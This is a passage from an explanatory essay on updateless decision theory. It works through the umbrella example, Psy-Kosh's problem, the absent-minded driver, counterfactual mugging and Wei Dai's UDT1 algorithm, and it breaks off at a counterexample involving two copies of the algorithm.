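# Updateless decision theory and conditioning on observations: should an agent keep caring about worlds it has ruled out?

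## What does conditioning on an observation remove from a decision?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. It needs options, preferences about the results, and some idea of how likely each result is. Most decision theorists say that when the agent observes something, it should discard every possibility the observation contradicts, spread its confidence over those that remain, and take the option that looks best given the new probabilities.

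Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), departs from this account. An updateless agent looks at the evidence but then acts as it would have planned to before looking, so the possibilities that the evidence contradicts keep their weight in the choice. This usually makes no difference to what the agent does, but when it does, the agent may accept a loss that, given what it now knows, brings it no benefit. Whether that is wise depends on what exactly an agent discards when it learns something, which an ordinary decision can show.

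### The umbrella

A commuter is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She puts the chance of rain at 0.4. She can listen to a forecast, which is right 80% of the time whether or not it rains.

Decision theorists use a number called *utility* to measure how good a result is by the agent's own standards. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 6 for her in any weather, because she stays dry but has to carry it. Going without it has a utility of 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains.

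A *world* is one complete way things might turn out, including what the agent observes. Only the weather and the forecast matter to this choice, so four worlds are enough. The probabilities she gives them before she hears the forecast are her *prior*.

| Weather | Forecast | Prior | Utility of carrying | Utility of going without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | "Rain" | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 6 | 0 |
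| Rain | "Dry" | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 6 | 0 |
| Dry | "Rain" | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 6 | 10 |
| Dry | "Dry" | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 6 | 10 |

She compares her two actions by their *expected utility*, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. If she had to leave without hearing the forecast, carrying would score 6 and going without would score 0.6 × 10, which is also 6. The two actions tie, so her choice depends entirely on the forecast.

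She turns on the radio, and the forecast is "rain". What she does next with her probabilities is *conditioning*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into simple operations, of which the main two are zeroing and rescaling. Zeroing means that every world in which the forecast was "dry" drops to probability 0. That leaves the rainy world at 0.32 and the dry one at 0.12, which add up to only 0.44. Rescaling means dividing both by 0.44 so that they sum to one again:

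$$P(\text{rain}\mid\text{"rain"})=\frac{0.32}{0.32+0.12}\approx 0.727,\qquad P(\text{dry}\mid\text{"rain"})=\frac{0.12}{0.44}\approx 0.273$$

This is Bayes' rule. In its general form, the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after an observation $o$ is

$$P(h\mid o)=\frac{P(o\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(o)}$$

and putting in 0.8 for $P(o\mid h)$, 0.4 for $P(h)$ and 0.44 for $P(o)$ gives the same 0.727. Dividing both weights by the same number keeps their ratio at 8 to 3, and there is a reason to want that. The forecast was "rain" in both of the surviving worlds, so hearing it gives her no ground for favouring either of them over the other beyond what she already had.

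By the new probabilities, carrying the umbrella still scores 6, while going without scores 0.273 × 10, or about 2.7. She takes the umbrella.

### Belief and concern

Only zeroing the "dry" forecasts affected her choice. If she had then forgotten to rescale, carrying would have scored 0.44 × 6 = 2.64 and going without 0.12 × 10 = 1.2. Both figures are smaller than the rescaled scores by the same factor, so carrying still wins. Rescaling cannot change which action scores highest, though it matters if someone asks her how likely rain is.

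Zeroing can, and it does two separate things. It changes what she believes, making her certain that the actual world is not one where the forecast was "dry". It also changes what she is trying to improve. Expected utility is a sum with one term for each world, and a world with probability 0 adds nothing to the sum, however well or badly things would have gone there. She then gives no weight to how her way of choosing fares in the *ruled-out worlds*, the ones that contradict what she has observed.

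People seldom separate the two, because the standard theory uses a single number for both. Economists call the second one "consequentialism", which Galanis, an economist at City, University of London, defines as the condition that preferences after new information must not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not happen. (Philosophers use that word for something else, so "separability" is the less confusing name.) Because this is a condition on preferences, someone could accept everything in the previous section about the chance of rain and still reject it.

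In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai separated the two jobs by treating probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and asking what the weights mean. On the mainstream reading, only one world is real, and the weights express beliefs about which one it is. On another reading, which Dai leaned towards, all the possible worlds are real, and the weights express how much the agent cares about each. Expected utility calculations can't show which reading is right, because they multiply each weight by a utility and the product is the same either way. In the umbrella table, going without contributes 1.2 in the world with weight 0.12, whether that weight measures confidence or concern.

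An obvious objection to the reading in terms of concern, raised in the discussion under the essay, is that if the weights are a matter of what one cares about, one could care only about worlds in which everything goes well. The reply was that people do not care in that way, and have no more reason to switch to such weights than to give every outcome infinite utility. This seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves the weights with no justification beyond the agent's own values. Dai accepted this. A prior has to come from somewhere, and its exact shape looked arbitrary on every reading Dai considered, which is at least permissible if the prior expresses values.

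Using this distinction does not require believing that all possible worlds are real. Someone who insures a house and has no fire that year does not conclude that the insurance was a mistake. She judges the purchase partly by how it would have helped her in a world with a fire, which she knows is not the actual one. An updateless agent takes the same attitude when making present choices. It can agree that the chance of rain is now 0.727 and still care how its choice would turn out in the worlds it has ruled out.

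It may sound odd for an agent to have the belief without using it to zero anything when it chooses. But the belief can emerge from a plan made entirely by the prior. Suppose that a friend will pay the commuter according to how well she predicts the weather. After the forecast she names a probability of rain, $q$, and she scores $\log q$ if it rains and $\log(1-q)$ if it does not, so that confidence in the wrong answer costs her dearly. Before hearing anything, she plans which number to name if the forecast is "rain". By her prior, that part of the plan is worth

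$$0.32\log q+0.12\log(1-q)$$

and this is greatest when $q=0.32/0.44$, which is 0.727 again. She never conditioned. She looked for the plan with the best average score over all four worlds, and the best plan has her name the number that conditioning would have given her.

Dai made the same point with an urn of five red and five white balls. An agent draws the balls one at a time. Before each draw, it states the probability that the ball will be red, and it receives a logarithmic score. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the share of red among the balls still in the urn. That share is 0.5 at the start, 4/9 if the first ball was red, and 0 once all five reds are out. An agent that conditions after every draw states the same probabilities.

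### The two procedures

The word *updateful* describes an agent that conditions and then chooses. Write $U(a,w)$ for the utility of taking action $a$ in world $w$. After observing $o$, the updateful agent takes the action

$$a^*(o)=\arg\max_a\sum_w P(w\mid o)\,U(a,w)$$

where "arg max" stands for whichever action makes the sum largest. The ruled-out worlds are still formally in the sum, but each of them has a probability of 0.

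An *updateless* agent does not start from actions. It starts from *policies*. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The commuter has two possible forecasts and two actions, which gives her four policies: always carry the umbrella, never carry it, carry it only on a forecast of "rain", or carry it only on a forecast of "dry". Write $\pi$ for a policy and $U(\pi,w)$ for the utility in world $w$ of an agent that follows it. The updateless agent finds

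$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_w P(w)\,U(\pi,w)$$

and then, having observed $o$, takes the action $\pi^*(o)$. The weights are now $P(w)$, the prior, where the updateful formula has $P(w\mid o)$. The observation comes in only at the end, when the agent looks up which part of the policy applies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, points out that the agent can do the whole calculation before any input arrives. So long as it remembers the winning policy, it never has to compute another expected utility. McAllister's version also lets the probabilities depend on the policy, which matters when the agent's way of choosing affects what it is likely to see. The commuter's umbrella has no such influence on the weather or the radio, so the plain prior will do for her.

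In the umbrella case, switching from $U(a,w)$ to $U(\pi,w)$ changes only the notation, because how well she does in a world depends only on what she does in that world. The switch is substantive when the result in one world depends on what the agent would have done after a different observation, perhaps because somebody has predicted its behaviour and acted on the prediction. Yudkowsky (2016) makes this distinction in *Updateless decision theories*. The two procedures produce identical policies in ordinary problems, but they can produce different ones when the payoff depends on the agent's response to inputs it never received.

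MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) stress in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that an agent must make two changes to act as it would have wanted to commit itself in advance. It must choose a policy instead of a single action, and it must stop conditioning on what it observes. The umbrella example shows why the first change does little without the second. Suppose the commuter hears "rain", conditions on it, and only then compares her four policies. "Always carry" and "carry only on a forecast of rain" now tie at 6, and the other two tie at about 2.7. What a policy prescribes for a forecast of "dry" no longer affects its score, because every world with that forecast has probability 0, so she is in effect just choosing whether to carry the umbrella after hearing "rain".

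Conditioning on an observation is different from conditioning on one's own action, which is the subject of an older dispute. Evidential decision theorists count an action as evidence about the rest of the world, while causal decision theorists count only what the action causes. MacDermott and colleagues treat this dispute as separate from the question of whether to update on observations. They combine three views of how a choice bears on outcomes (evidential, causal, and a third that traces the logical consequences of running a given decision procedure) with the updateful and updateless ways of handling observations, which gives six distinct theories. An updateless agent can therefore be either causal or evidential.

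Despite its name, an updateless agent can respond to evidence. Two of the commuter's four policies depend on the forecast, and an updateless commuter can choose either. By her prior, the best of the four is to carry the umbrella only when the forecast is "rain". Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent that selects policies can always act as if it were conditioning on everything it sees, whereas a conditioning agent can't always do the reverse. The actions an updateful agent would choose after each possible observation together form a policy, so that policy is among the updateless agent's options. The updateless agent rejects it only if another policy scores better by the prior.

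The dispute is over whether an agent should still follow the policy that is better by the prior after it has made an observation. By then, it may know that it is not in any of the worlds that made that policy attractive, and choosing for their sake would mean accepting a worse result in the world that is left. Updateless agents and agents that update can both believe the evidence, so believing it does not settle the question.

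Both formulas maximise expected utility, but so far the only reason given for doing so is custom. The best-known arguments that a rational agent must maximise expected utility depend on the independence axiom, and a common defence of that axiom relies on the agent disregarding whatever its observations have ruled out. An agent that does not do this when it chooses needs some other reason to rank its policies by expected utility.

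## When does a plan made in advance match a choice made after the observation?

The commuter makes the same choice about her umbrella whether she plans beforehand or waits for the forecast and conditions on it. The two procedures must agree whatever the numbers in the example, and they must also agree in a large class of other decisions. The proof is short and relies on one assumption about payoffs, so updateful and updateless agents can choose differently only where that assumption fails.

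### Splitting the sum

Take the updateless agent's score for a policy, $\sum_w P(w)\,U(\pi,w)$, and suppose that the result in each world depends only on the action the agent takes in that world, in response to what it observes there. If it observes $o$ in world $w$, then $U(\pi,w)$ is simply $U(\pi(o),w)$. Each world contains one observation, so the worlds fall into groups, one group per observation, and the sum splits in the same way:

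$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(\pi,w)=\sum_o\sum_{w\in o}P(w)\,U(\pi(o),w)=\sum_o P(o)\sum_{w\in o} P(w\mid o)\,U(\pi(o),w)$$

Here $w\in o$ means that the agent observes $o$ in world $w$. The last step factors out $P(o)$, which turns the prior weights in each group into conditional probabilities.

The action the policy prescribes for a forecast of "rain" appears only in the "rain" group. The planner can therefore pick the best action for each group without looking at the others. The inner sum is what an updateful agent maximises after observing $o$, and multiplying it by $P(o)$ does not change which action is best. The planner and the updateful agent therefore choose the same actions, except possibly when there are ties or when an observation had zero probability.

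The commuter's four worlds make two groups. Each entry below is the amount an action adds to her prior expected utility.

| Forecast | Carry the umbrella | Go without |
|---|---|---|
| "Rain" | 0.44 × 6 = 2.64 | 0.12 × 10 = 1.20 |
| "Dry" | 0.56 × 6 = 3.36 | 0.48 × 10 = 4.80 |

A policy takes one entry from each row. Always carrying scores 2.64 + 3.36 = 6, and never carrying scores 1.20 + 4.80 = 6. Following the forecast scores 2.64 + 4.80 = 7.44, and doing the reverse scores 1.20 + 3.36 = 4.56. The best policy takes the larger entry in each row. An agent that waits for the forecast and conditions on it will take the same entries, since it compares only the two numbers in one row. The radio is worth 1.44 to her, the difference between 7.44 and the 6 she could get without it.

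Much of statistics and engineering relies on this result. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, derives it for an agent that acts once and cannot change the world's hidden state or how observations depend on it. Such an agent can discard everything about the observation except the conditional probabilities it leads to. It also gains nothing by acting at random, because the score of a random choice is an average of the scores of the actions it mixes, which cannot exceed the best of them.

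The agent in Dai's urn example acts ten times in one world, predicting the colour of each ball as it comes out. The split still works because the logarithmic scores add up and no prediction affects another's score. In the sample run in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent's total score, with logarithms to base 2, is about −7.98, against −10 for an agent that predicts 0.5 every time. Dai also suggests that the agent could find its policy by repeatedly generating a random rule that maps each history of draws to a prediction and calculating the rule's average score, until it finds a rule close to the best one.

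Dai's proposal has its own version of the assumption behind the split. When an agent receives an input, it may leave a world out of its calculation if it never receives that input there and nothing there depends on how it responds to that input. Conditioning excludes worlds based on the first condition alone. In the umbrella case the second condition also holds, because what the commuter does on hearing "rain" has no effect on a day when the radio says "dry".

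### Where the split fails

What happens in a ruled-out world can depend on how the agent responds to what it has actually observed. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a predictor rewards the agent in one world only if it would have paid in another. The sum over worlds also doesn't split neatly by observation when a single policy operates more than once and the payoff depends on the combined actions. This can happen because one agent acts repeatedly without being able to tell the occasions apart, or because several agents reason alike. Finally, an agent's preferences may link worlds, so that the value of a result in one depends on what happens in the others, and then there may be no sum over worlds to split.

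One policy can be used repeatedly without a predictor or unusual preferences, for example among ten ordinary people who all want the same thing.

### Ten people and one coin

Psy-Kosh's problem is named after a forum user. It is based on a puzzle about copies of a person waking up in coloured rooms. Psy-Kosh pointed out that the same difficulty arises without copying, when ordinary people draw marbles.

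In a later version, ten people care only about how much money a charity receives. They go into separate rooms, and an organiser flips a fair coin. On heads, the organiser picks one of the ten at random to be a "decider". On tails, nine of them become deciders. Each person learns whether he or she is a decider but nothing about the others. Every decider then answers "yea" or "nay". If they all say "nay", the charity receives $700, however the coin landed. If they all say "yea", it receives $1,000 on tails but only $100 on heads. If they disagree, it receives nothing.

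Suppose the ten can agree on a policy beforehand. "Yea" would bring in 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = $550 on average, and "nay" would bring in $700 for certain, so they should agree on "nay".

One of them now learns that she is a decider. This was likelier on tails, where nine people in ten are deciders, than on heads, where one in ten is. By Bayes' rule the probability of tails is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1}=0.9$$

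If all the deciders say "yea", she now expects the charity to receive 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910. "Nay" is still worth $700. After conditioning, she seems to have reason to abandon the agreement, and so does every other decider. But if the deciders always act on this reasoning, the charity will receive $550 on average.

Her update is correct. If she had to bet her own money on the coin, 0.9 would be the right probability to use. The problem arises when we put the worlds she has ruled out back into the table.

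| Coin | Is she a decider? | Prior | Donation if deciders say "yea" | Donation if deciders say "nay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Yes | 0.45 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Heads | Yes | 0.05 | $100 | $700 |
| Tails | No | 0.05 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Heads | No | 0.45 | $100 | $700 |

The two rows in which she is a decider contribute 450 + 5 = 455 to the value of "yea" and 350 to the value of "nay". After conditioning, she divides both figures by 0.5 and compares 910 with 700. The other two rows contribute 50 + 45 = 95 to "yea" and 350 to "nay". She has given those rows zero probability, but somebody else is a decider in them and follows the same policy. Compared with "nay", a policy of saying "yea" gains 105 in the rows she kept and loses 255 in the rows she dropped.

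Good evidence leads the group astray because of whom it misleads. However the coin lands, nine of the ten people will judge it correctly from what they learn and one will be misled. That person has no say if the coin lands tails but is the sole decider if it lands heads.

A small change to the rules makes conditioning the right procedure again. Suppose the ten people have no say, and an outsider opens one door at random, sees whether the person behind it is a decider, and answers for the whole group. On seeing a decider, the outsider also puts tails at 0.9 and expects $910 from "yea". Saying "yea" after seeing a decider and "nay" otherwise earns an average of 0.5 × 910 + 0.5 × 700 = $805, more than the $700 from always saying "nay". The evidence, the probability and the sums of money are the same as before, but now only one answer counts in each world, and it is a response to what the outsider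 saw in that world.

In the original problem, the $910 figure also depends on the assumption that the other deciders will all say "yea" if she does. Suppose instead that she takes their answers as given. If she expects them to say "nay", then saying "yea" will cause a disagreement on tails and is worth only 0.1 × 100 = $10, so she should say "nay" too. If she expects them to say "yea", her own "yea" is worth $910 and her "nay" only 0.1 × 700 = $70. Each pattern is therefore stable once the deciders expect it. Deciders who condition need not end up in the worse pattern, but if they do, none of them has a reason to switch.

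She could also keep the update but divide the responsibility for the result among the people who produce it. On tails she is one of nine, so she takes a ninth of the responsibility, while on heads she takes all of it. Her weights of 0.9 for tails and 0.1 for heads become 0.1 and 0.1, so she decides as if the coin were at even odds, and "nay" wins by 700 to 550. This gives the right answer by undoing the update's effect on the choice. An agent that ranks policies by the prior reaches the same answer without a separate rule about responsibility.

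### The absent-minded driver

A person who forgets what he has done can act as several deciders. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagined a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. In the bar, he knows these payoffs, and he knows that the intersections look identical to him and that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

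If he must settle on one action for every intersection, he can't get home. Exiting always means exiting at the first intersection, so his best plan is to continue, for a payoff of 1. He can do better with a random device that tells him to continue with probability $p$, which he consults afresh each time. His expected payoff is then

$$p^2\cdot 1+p(1-p)\cdot 4=4p-3p^2$$

This is greatest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Even tossing a coin would give him 1.25. Randomising helps him because he applies one policy twice, so $p$ appears squared. It could never help Simeone's agent. Following work by Isbell from 1957, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can beat every fixed plan only when a decision maker is absent-minded, meaning unable to tell apart two points on the same path.

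He sets off and comes to an intersection. He was certain to reach one, so his arrival rules out no world, but he doesn't know which intersection it is. If he made this trip many times with $p=2/3$, he would reach the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, which suggests that he should set $\alpha$, his probability of being at the first, to 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Piccione and Rubinstein warn that this only looks like Bayes' rule. He may pass through both intersections on one trip, so they are not mutually exclusive, and their probabilities of 1 and 2/3 add up to more than one before he rescales them.

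He now reconsiders his plan. If he continues with probability $p$ from here on, he expects

$$\alpha\,[\,p^2+4p(1-p)\,]+(1-\alpha)\,[\,p+4(1-p)\,]$$

and the best choice is $p=(7\alpha-3)/6\alpha$, or zero if that is negative. With $\alpha=0.6$ it comes to 1/3. By his present beliefs, switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8, while keeping to 2/3 is worth 1.6. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 every night would average exactly 1, which is no better than going straight to the motel.

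The recommendation is also inconsistent with the belief it is based on. If he would have reasoned the same way at an earlier intersection, he is less likely to have got past it, so $\alpha$ should be higher than 0.6. The belief and the choice are consistent if he continues with probability 4/9. This policy averages about 1.19, which is still worse than the plan he made in the bar.

Piccione and Rubinstein thought the conflict was sharpest when the driver has no random device. A driver who has planned to continue gives each intersection a probability of 1/2, and finds that exiting is worth 2 while continuing is worth 1. But if he then infers that he would also have exited at the first intersection, he must be at the first one now, where exiting is worth 0, so he should continue after all. This reasoning conflicts with the modest principle that someone who has picked the best plan need not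 reconsider it unless his information or tastes have changed, and the driver's have not.

Other theorists thought that the driver had simply misjudged what he controls. According to Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the considerations at the planning stage and on the road do differ, but no paradox results. At an intersection he can decide only what to do there. Whatever he does at the other one, he must take as given, while recognising that the same reasoning will apply in both places. So let him assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, and put $\alpha$ at 0.6. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing now is worth

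$$0.6\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4\right)+0.4\cdot 1=1.6$$

The two actions tie, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. For this driver, 2/3 is also the only probability that passes the test. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper of the same year, Aumann, Hart and Perry restate the result that the optimal decision at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

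This answers the claim that updating must conflict with planning. The calculation that gave 1/3 assumed that the driver, while at one intersection, could change his behaviour at both. However, bad plans can pass the test as well as good ones. Suppose the payoffs are 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for passing both, so that continuing is best. A driver whose policy is always to exit knows that he is at the first intersection. He expects that if he continues now he will exit at the second and get 0, so he exits and gets 1. He has the same difficulty as the group in which everyone expects everyone else to say "yea". Aumann, Hart and Perry responded that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his choices only before he starts out. Their response relies on the advance plan to pick the right policy and uses the calculation on the road only to confirm it.

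Piccione and Rubinstein replied to this and other papers in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They were not persuaded that the driver controls only his present action. Their critics had called the alternative a "mysterious psychic process", but Piccione and Rubinstein found it at least as mysterious for a driver to treat a change of mind as a single event, with no bearing on what he will do when he faces identical circumstances again. They concluded that there are several reasonable ways to analyse the problem and that decision theory does not settle which is right.

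An updateless driver does not need $\alpha$ to decide whether to continue. He chooses the $p$ with the highest expected payoff as calculated at the bar, so he continues with probability 2/3 at any intersection he reaches. If a passenger offers him a bet on which intersection they are at, he also needs a policy for the bet.

### Does updating count the evidence twice?

A participant who assumes that every decider will answer as she does is following evidential decision theory (EDT), as is a driver who assumes he will do the same thing at both intersections. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, has argued that an agent that reasons this way and also updates on its observations will count the same evidence twice. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) disputes this argument.

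In Christiano's example, an agent initially thinks a mathematical statement has a 50% chance of being true. A calculator that is right 99% of the time says that it is true. The agent can then take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. An agent that is 99% confident in the statement should refuse, because the bet loses about $9 on average (0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000).

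Now suppose that the universe is large enough to contain a great number of copies of the agent, $N$ of them, each with its own calculator and the same offer. The agent cares about their total winnings. It reasons that every copy whose calculator says "true" will do as it does. If the statement is true, there are 0.99$N$ such copies, and together they win $0.99$N$. If it is false, there are only 0.01$N$, and together they lose $10$N$. Weighting these totals by its updated probabilities, the agent finds that accepting is worth

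$$0.99\times 0.99N-0.01\times 10N\approx 0.88N$$

dollars, and it accepts. Weighting them by the prior gives 0.5 × 0.99$N$ − 0.5 × 10$N$, or about −4.5$N$. The bet is terrible after all. The calculator's reliability came into the first calculation as odds of 99 to 1 in the agent's beliefs, and came in again as a ratio of 99 to 1 in the number of copies that bet. Multiplied together, they make the agent act as though it were 99.99% certain.

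Christiano proposes counting the copies without updating. An evidential agent that cares about everyone whose choice is correlated with its own already adds up the results for all of them. This sum produces the effect that updating describes, so the agent does not need to update first. The same double counting occurs in Psy-Kosh's problem. The decider's 0.9 probability of tails already reflects the fact that tails produces nine times as many deciders, and each of the nine then credits her own answer with the whole $1,000.

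DiGiovanni does not deny that the combination leads to bets that look bad in advance. The essay includes an example, adapted from the philosopher Rachael Briggs, of a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and offer a woman called Beauty a bet that, in one version of the numbers, pays her $17 on heads and costs her $14 on tails. She takes it. They then put her to sleep. They wake her once on heads, and on two separate days on tails, and she can't tell which waking it is. Each time, they offer a bet that costs her $19 on heads and pays $6 on tails. If she gives tails a probability of 2/3 because it contains twice as many wakings, and also expects to win the bet twice on tails, she values the offer at 2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19, or about $1.67. She accepts, and loses $2 overall whichever way the coin fell.

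In defence of updating, DiGiovanni argues that an agent chooses among the actions open to it at the time. If Beauty updates but can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the later bet. If she can't bind herself, then on waking she has good reason to think tails more likely, and the bet is favourable by her beliefs. On this view, accepting it is not a mistake just because she would have wanted on Sunday to refuse it. This assumes that she has no reason to follow her Sunday preferences after she wakes, which an updateless agent denies. DiGiovanni recognises this and treats it as a disagreement about basic principles.

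Another argument in the essay is stronger against Christiano's remedy. The double count arises only for an agent that is evidential and cares about its copies. If the copies in the calculator case were selfish, each would work out its own loss of $9 and refuse the bet, so updating would do no harm. If bad bets are a reason not to update, then the probability an agent gives the statement should depend on how much it cares about its copies and which decision theory it favours. DiGiovanni finds this bizarre, since beliefs are supposed to follow the evidence. One commenter agreed that it was bizarre but thought it counted equally against the combination DiGiovanni was defending.

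Refusing to update can also go wrong. In another of DiGiovanni's cases, ten people close their eyes, and a coin toss determines whether one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket (heads) or all ten do (tails). Everyone in a red jacket may accept a deal that, for example, pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Suppose a selfish participant sees that her jacket is red but rules out only worlds in which nobody has a red jacket. There are no such worlds, so she leaves the probability of heads at 1/2 and values the deal at $2. Before the toss, however, she had only a one-in-ten chance of getting a red jacket on heads, so a policy of accepting was worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.5 × 1, an average loss of 25 cents. With ordinary conditioning, she would assign heads a probability of 1/11 and refuse.

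This case counts against a rule for forming beliefs, but not against ranking policies by the prior, which also leads her to refuse. Each person's payoff here depends only on her own response to her own jacket, so the sum splits and planning agrees with conditioning, as it did for the commuter. DiGiovanni notes that an updateless evidential agent acts the same whichever updating rule it uses. Such an agent can believe that the coin probably landed tails in Psy-Kosh's problem and still say "nay". Christiano's objection therefore applies to using updated beliefs in a calculation that already counts the copies, and leaves open what anyone should believe.

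An agent that updates can still keep to its plan in Psy-Kosh's problem and on the highway. If it takes the other choices as given and expects them to follow the best plan, it has no reason to depart from that plan itself. This is possible because the other choices still matter in worlds it has not ruled out. When following the plan helps only in worlds that contradict what the agent has seen, conditioning removes all of the benefit and leaves the loss, whatever the agent expects other deciders to do.

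## How does an updateless agent decide?

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a March 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which the better policy helps only in a world the agent has ruled out. An imaginary being called Omega, which reliably predicts people's choices and never lies, tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 after tails.

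| Coin | Prior | Result for an agent that would pay after tails | Result for an agent that would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Tails | 0.5 | −$100 | $0 |

By the prior, the policy of paying is worth

$$0.5\times 10{,}000-0.5\times 100=4{,}950$$

dollars, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, an updateful agent gives the heads row a probability of zero, compares a loss of $100 with no loss, and refuses. An updateless agent keeps both rows and pays.

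Nesov ruled out the usual reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it can't gain from a reputation for paying. It also couldn't commit to paying in advance, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed. If it had known earlier, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, and then even an updateful agent would hand over the $100. Nesov also made the coin deterministic, so that nobody could use the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics to claim that another version of the agent collects the $10,000. Philosophers and forum writers disagree about whether paying is rational on these terms.

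Updateless choice also differs from resolute choice, though the two can look alike. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* (2026) says that a resolute agent carries out a plan it chose earlier, while an updateless agent chooses its policy from a standpoint before the observation. An agent that had never heard of Omega before the coin landed has no earlier plan to carry out, so it cannot choose resolutely, but it can still work out afterwards which policy was best by its prior.

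Omega doesn't need to be infallible. Suppose after heads it rewards a share $r$ of the agents that would pay and a share $s$ of those that would not. The policy of paying then gains 0.5 × 10,000 × ($r$ − $s$) on average and costs 0.5 × 100, so it is better whenever $r$ − $s$ is more than 0.01. A predictor that is right 51% of the time about each group is accurate enough, since $r$ − $s$ is then 0.02.

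An updateless agent's choice can depend heavily on its prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined an opposite being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability $p$ and Omega otherwise, refusing Omega is worth 10,000$p$ dollars and paying is worth 4,950(1 − $p$). Paying is better only if $p$ is below about 0.33. An agent facing Omega knows that it has not met No-mega, but if it is updateless it must still use the value of $p$ from before the meeting. This follows from the procedure, although another commenter found it obviously wrong. It means that a description of the world an updateless agent is in is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

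### Dai's algorithm

Nesov asked whether giving up the $100 counts as winning, but offered no general procedure for deciding. That August, Dai proposed one in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. According to a *Timeline of decision theory*, the post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory", and people now call the version it describes UDT1.

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, $S$. The algorithm receives an input, $X$, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output, $Y$. To choose well, it needs to know what would happen if $S$ returned $Y$ on input $X$ instead of something else.

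If $S$ returns $Y$ on input $X$, any program that calls $S$ with $X$ will receive $Y$. The choice of $Y$ also affects programs that never call $S$ but contain different code that always gives the same output. If a program contains code that always returns the first bit of $S$'s output, the choice determines that bit. Dai treats a physical universe as a program that runs $S$ somewhere inside it. An agent that doesn't know which universe it is in has a list of candidate programs, $P_1, P_2, P_3$ and so on, and preferences about how each of them runs.

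McAllister wrote this out as a formula. Let $E$ stand for a full set of execution histories, one for each program on the list, where an execution history is a record of everything that happens when the program runs. A utility function $U$ measures how good each set of histories is. The last ingredient is what Dai called a "mathematical intuition", $M$. Given an input, an output and a set of histories, it returns the probability that the programs would run in that way if $S$ returned that output on that input. The agent scores each possible output by

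$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_E M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

and returns the one with the highest score. Because $U$ takes all the histories together, it can express preferences that link one world to another. When there are no such links, it is a sum of separate utilities for the programs, each weighted by its prior probability.

No step in this procedure sets a probability to zero. The input $X$ appears in the formula to identify the decision the agent is making, namely what $S$ returns when it receives $X$. It isn't used as evidence about which program is real, so a program that never gives $S$ the input $X$ keeps its full weight. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 post that recounts the history of the theory, describes observations as a way for the agent to locate itself, rather than a reason to think the rest of the tree of possibilities doesn't exist.

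Counterfactual mugging is one of Dai's own examples. The world program takes the result of the coin toss as its argument, and the agent starts with $100. If the coin lands tails, the program calls $S$ with the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if the output is "pay". If it lands heads, the program instead runs a routine that predicts what $S$ would return on the input "tails", and it adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay". (Dai's version swaps heads and tails.)

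The agent now receives the input "tails" and considers each output. If $S$ returns "pay", the agent has nothing left after tails and, if the prediction is accurate, $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If $S$ returns "refuse", the agent has $100 either way. Paying is better by $4,950 on average, as before, so the agent pays.

The calculation depends on inferring that if $S$ returns 'pay' on this input, the predictor's routine also returns 'pay'. To infer this, the agent has to examine the routine, judge how accurate it is, and conclude that the routine's result would change with the agent's own output. Dai leaves this inference to the mathematical intuition and does not explain how to make it.

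### Two copies that must give different answers

UDT1 chooses an output only for the input it has received. Dai had often described it as finding the best function from inputs to outputs and then following it, because he assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best function overall. In 2010, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* corrected UDT1 in response to a counterexample.

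In the counterexample, a world program runs the algorithm twice, once with input 1 and once with input 2. Each copy must return A or B. Each receives $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. Both copies care only about the total payout.

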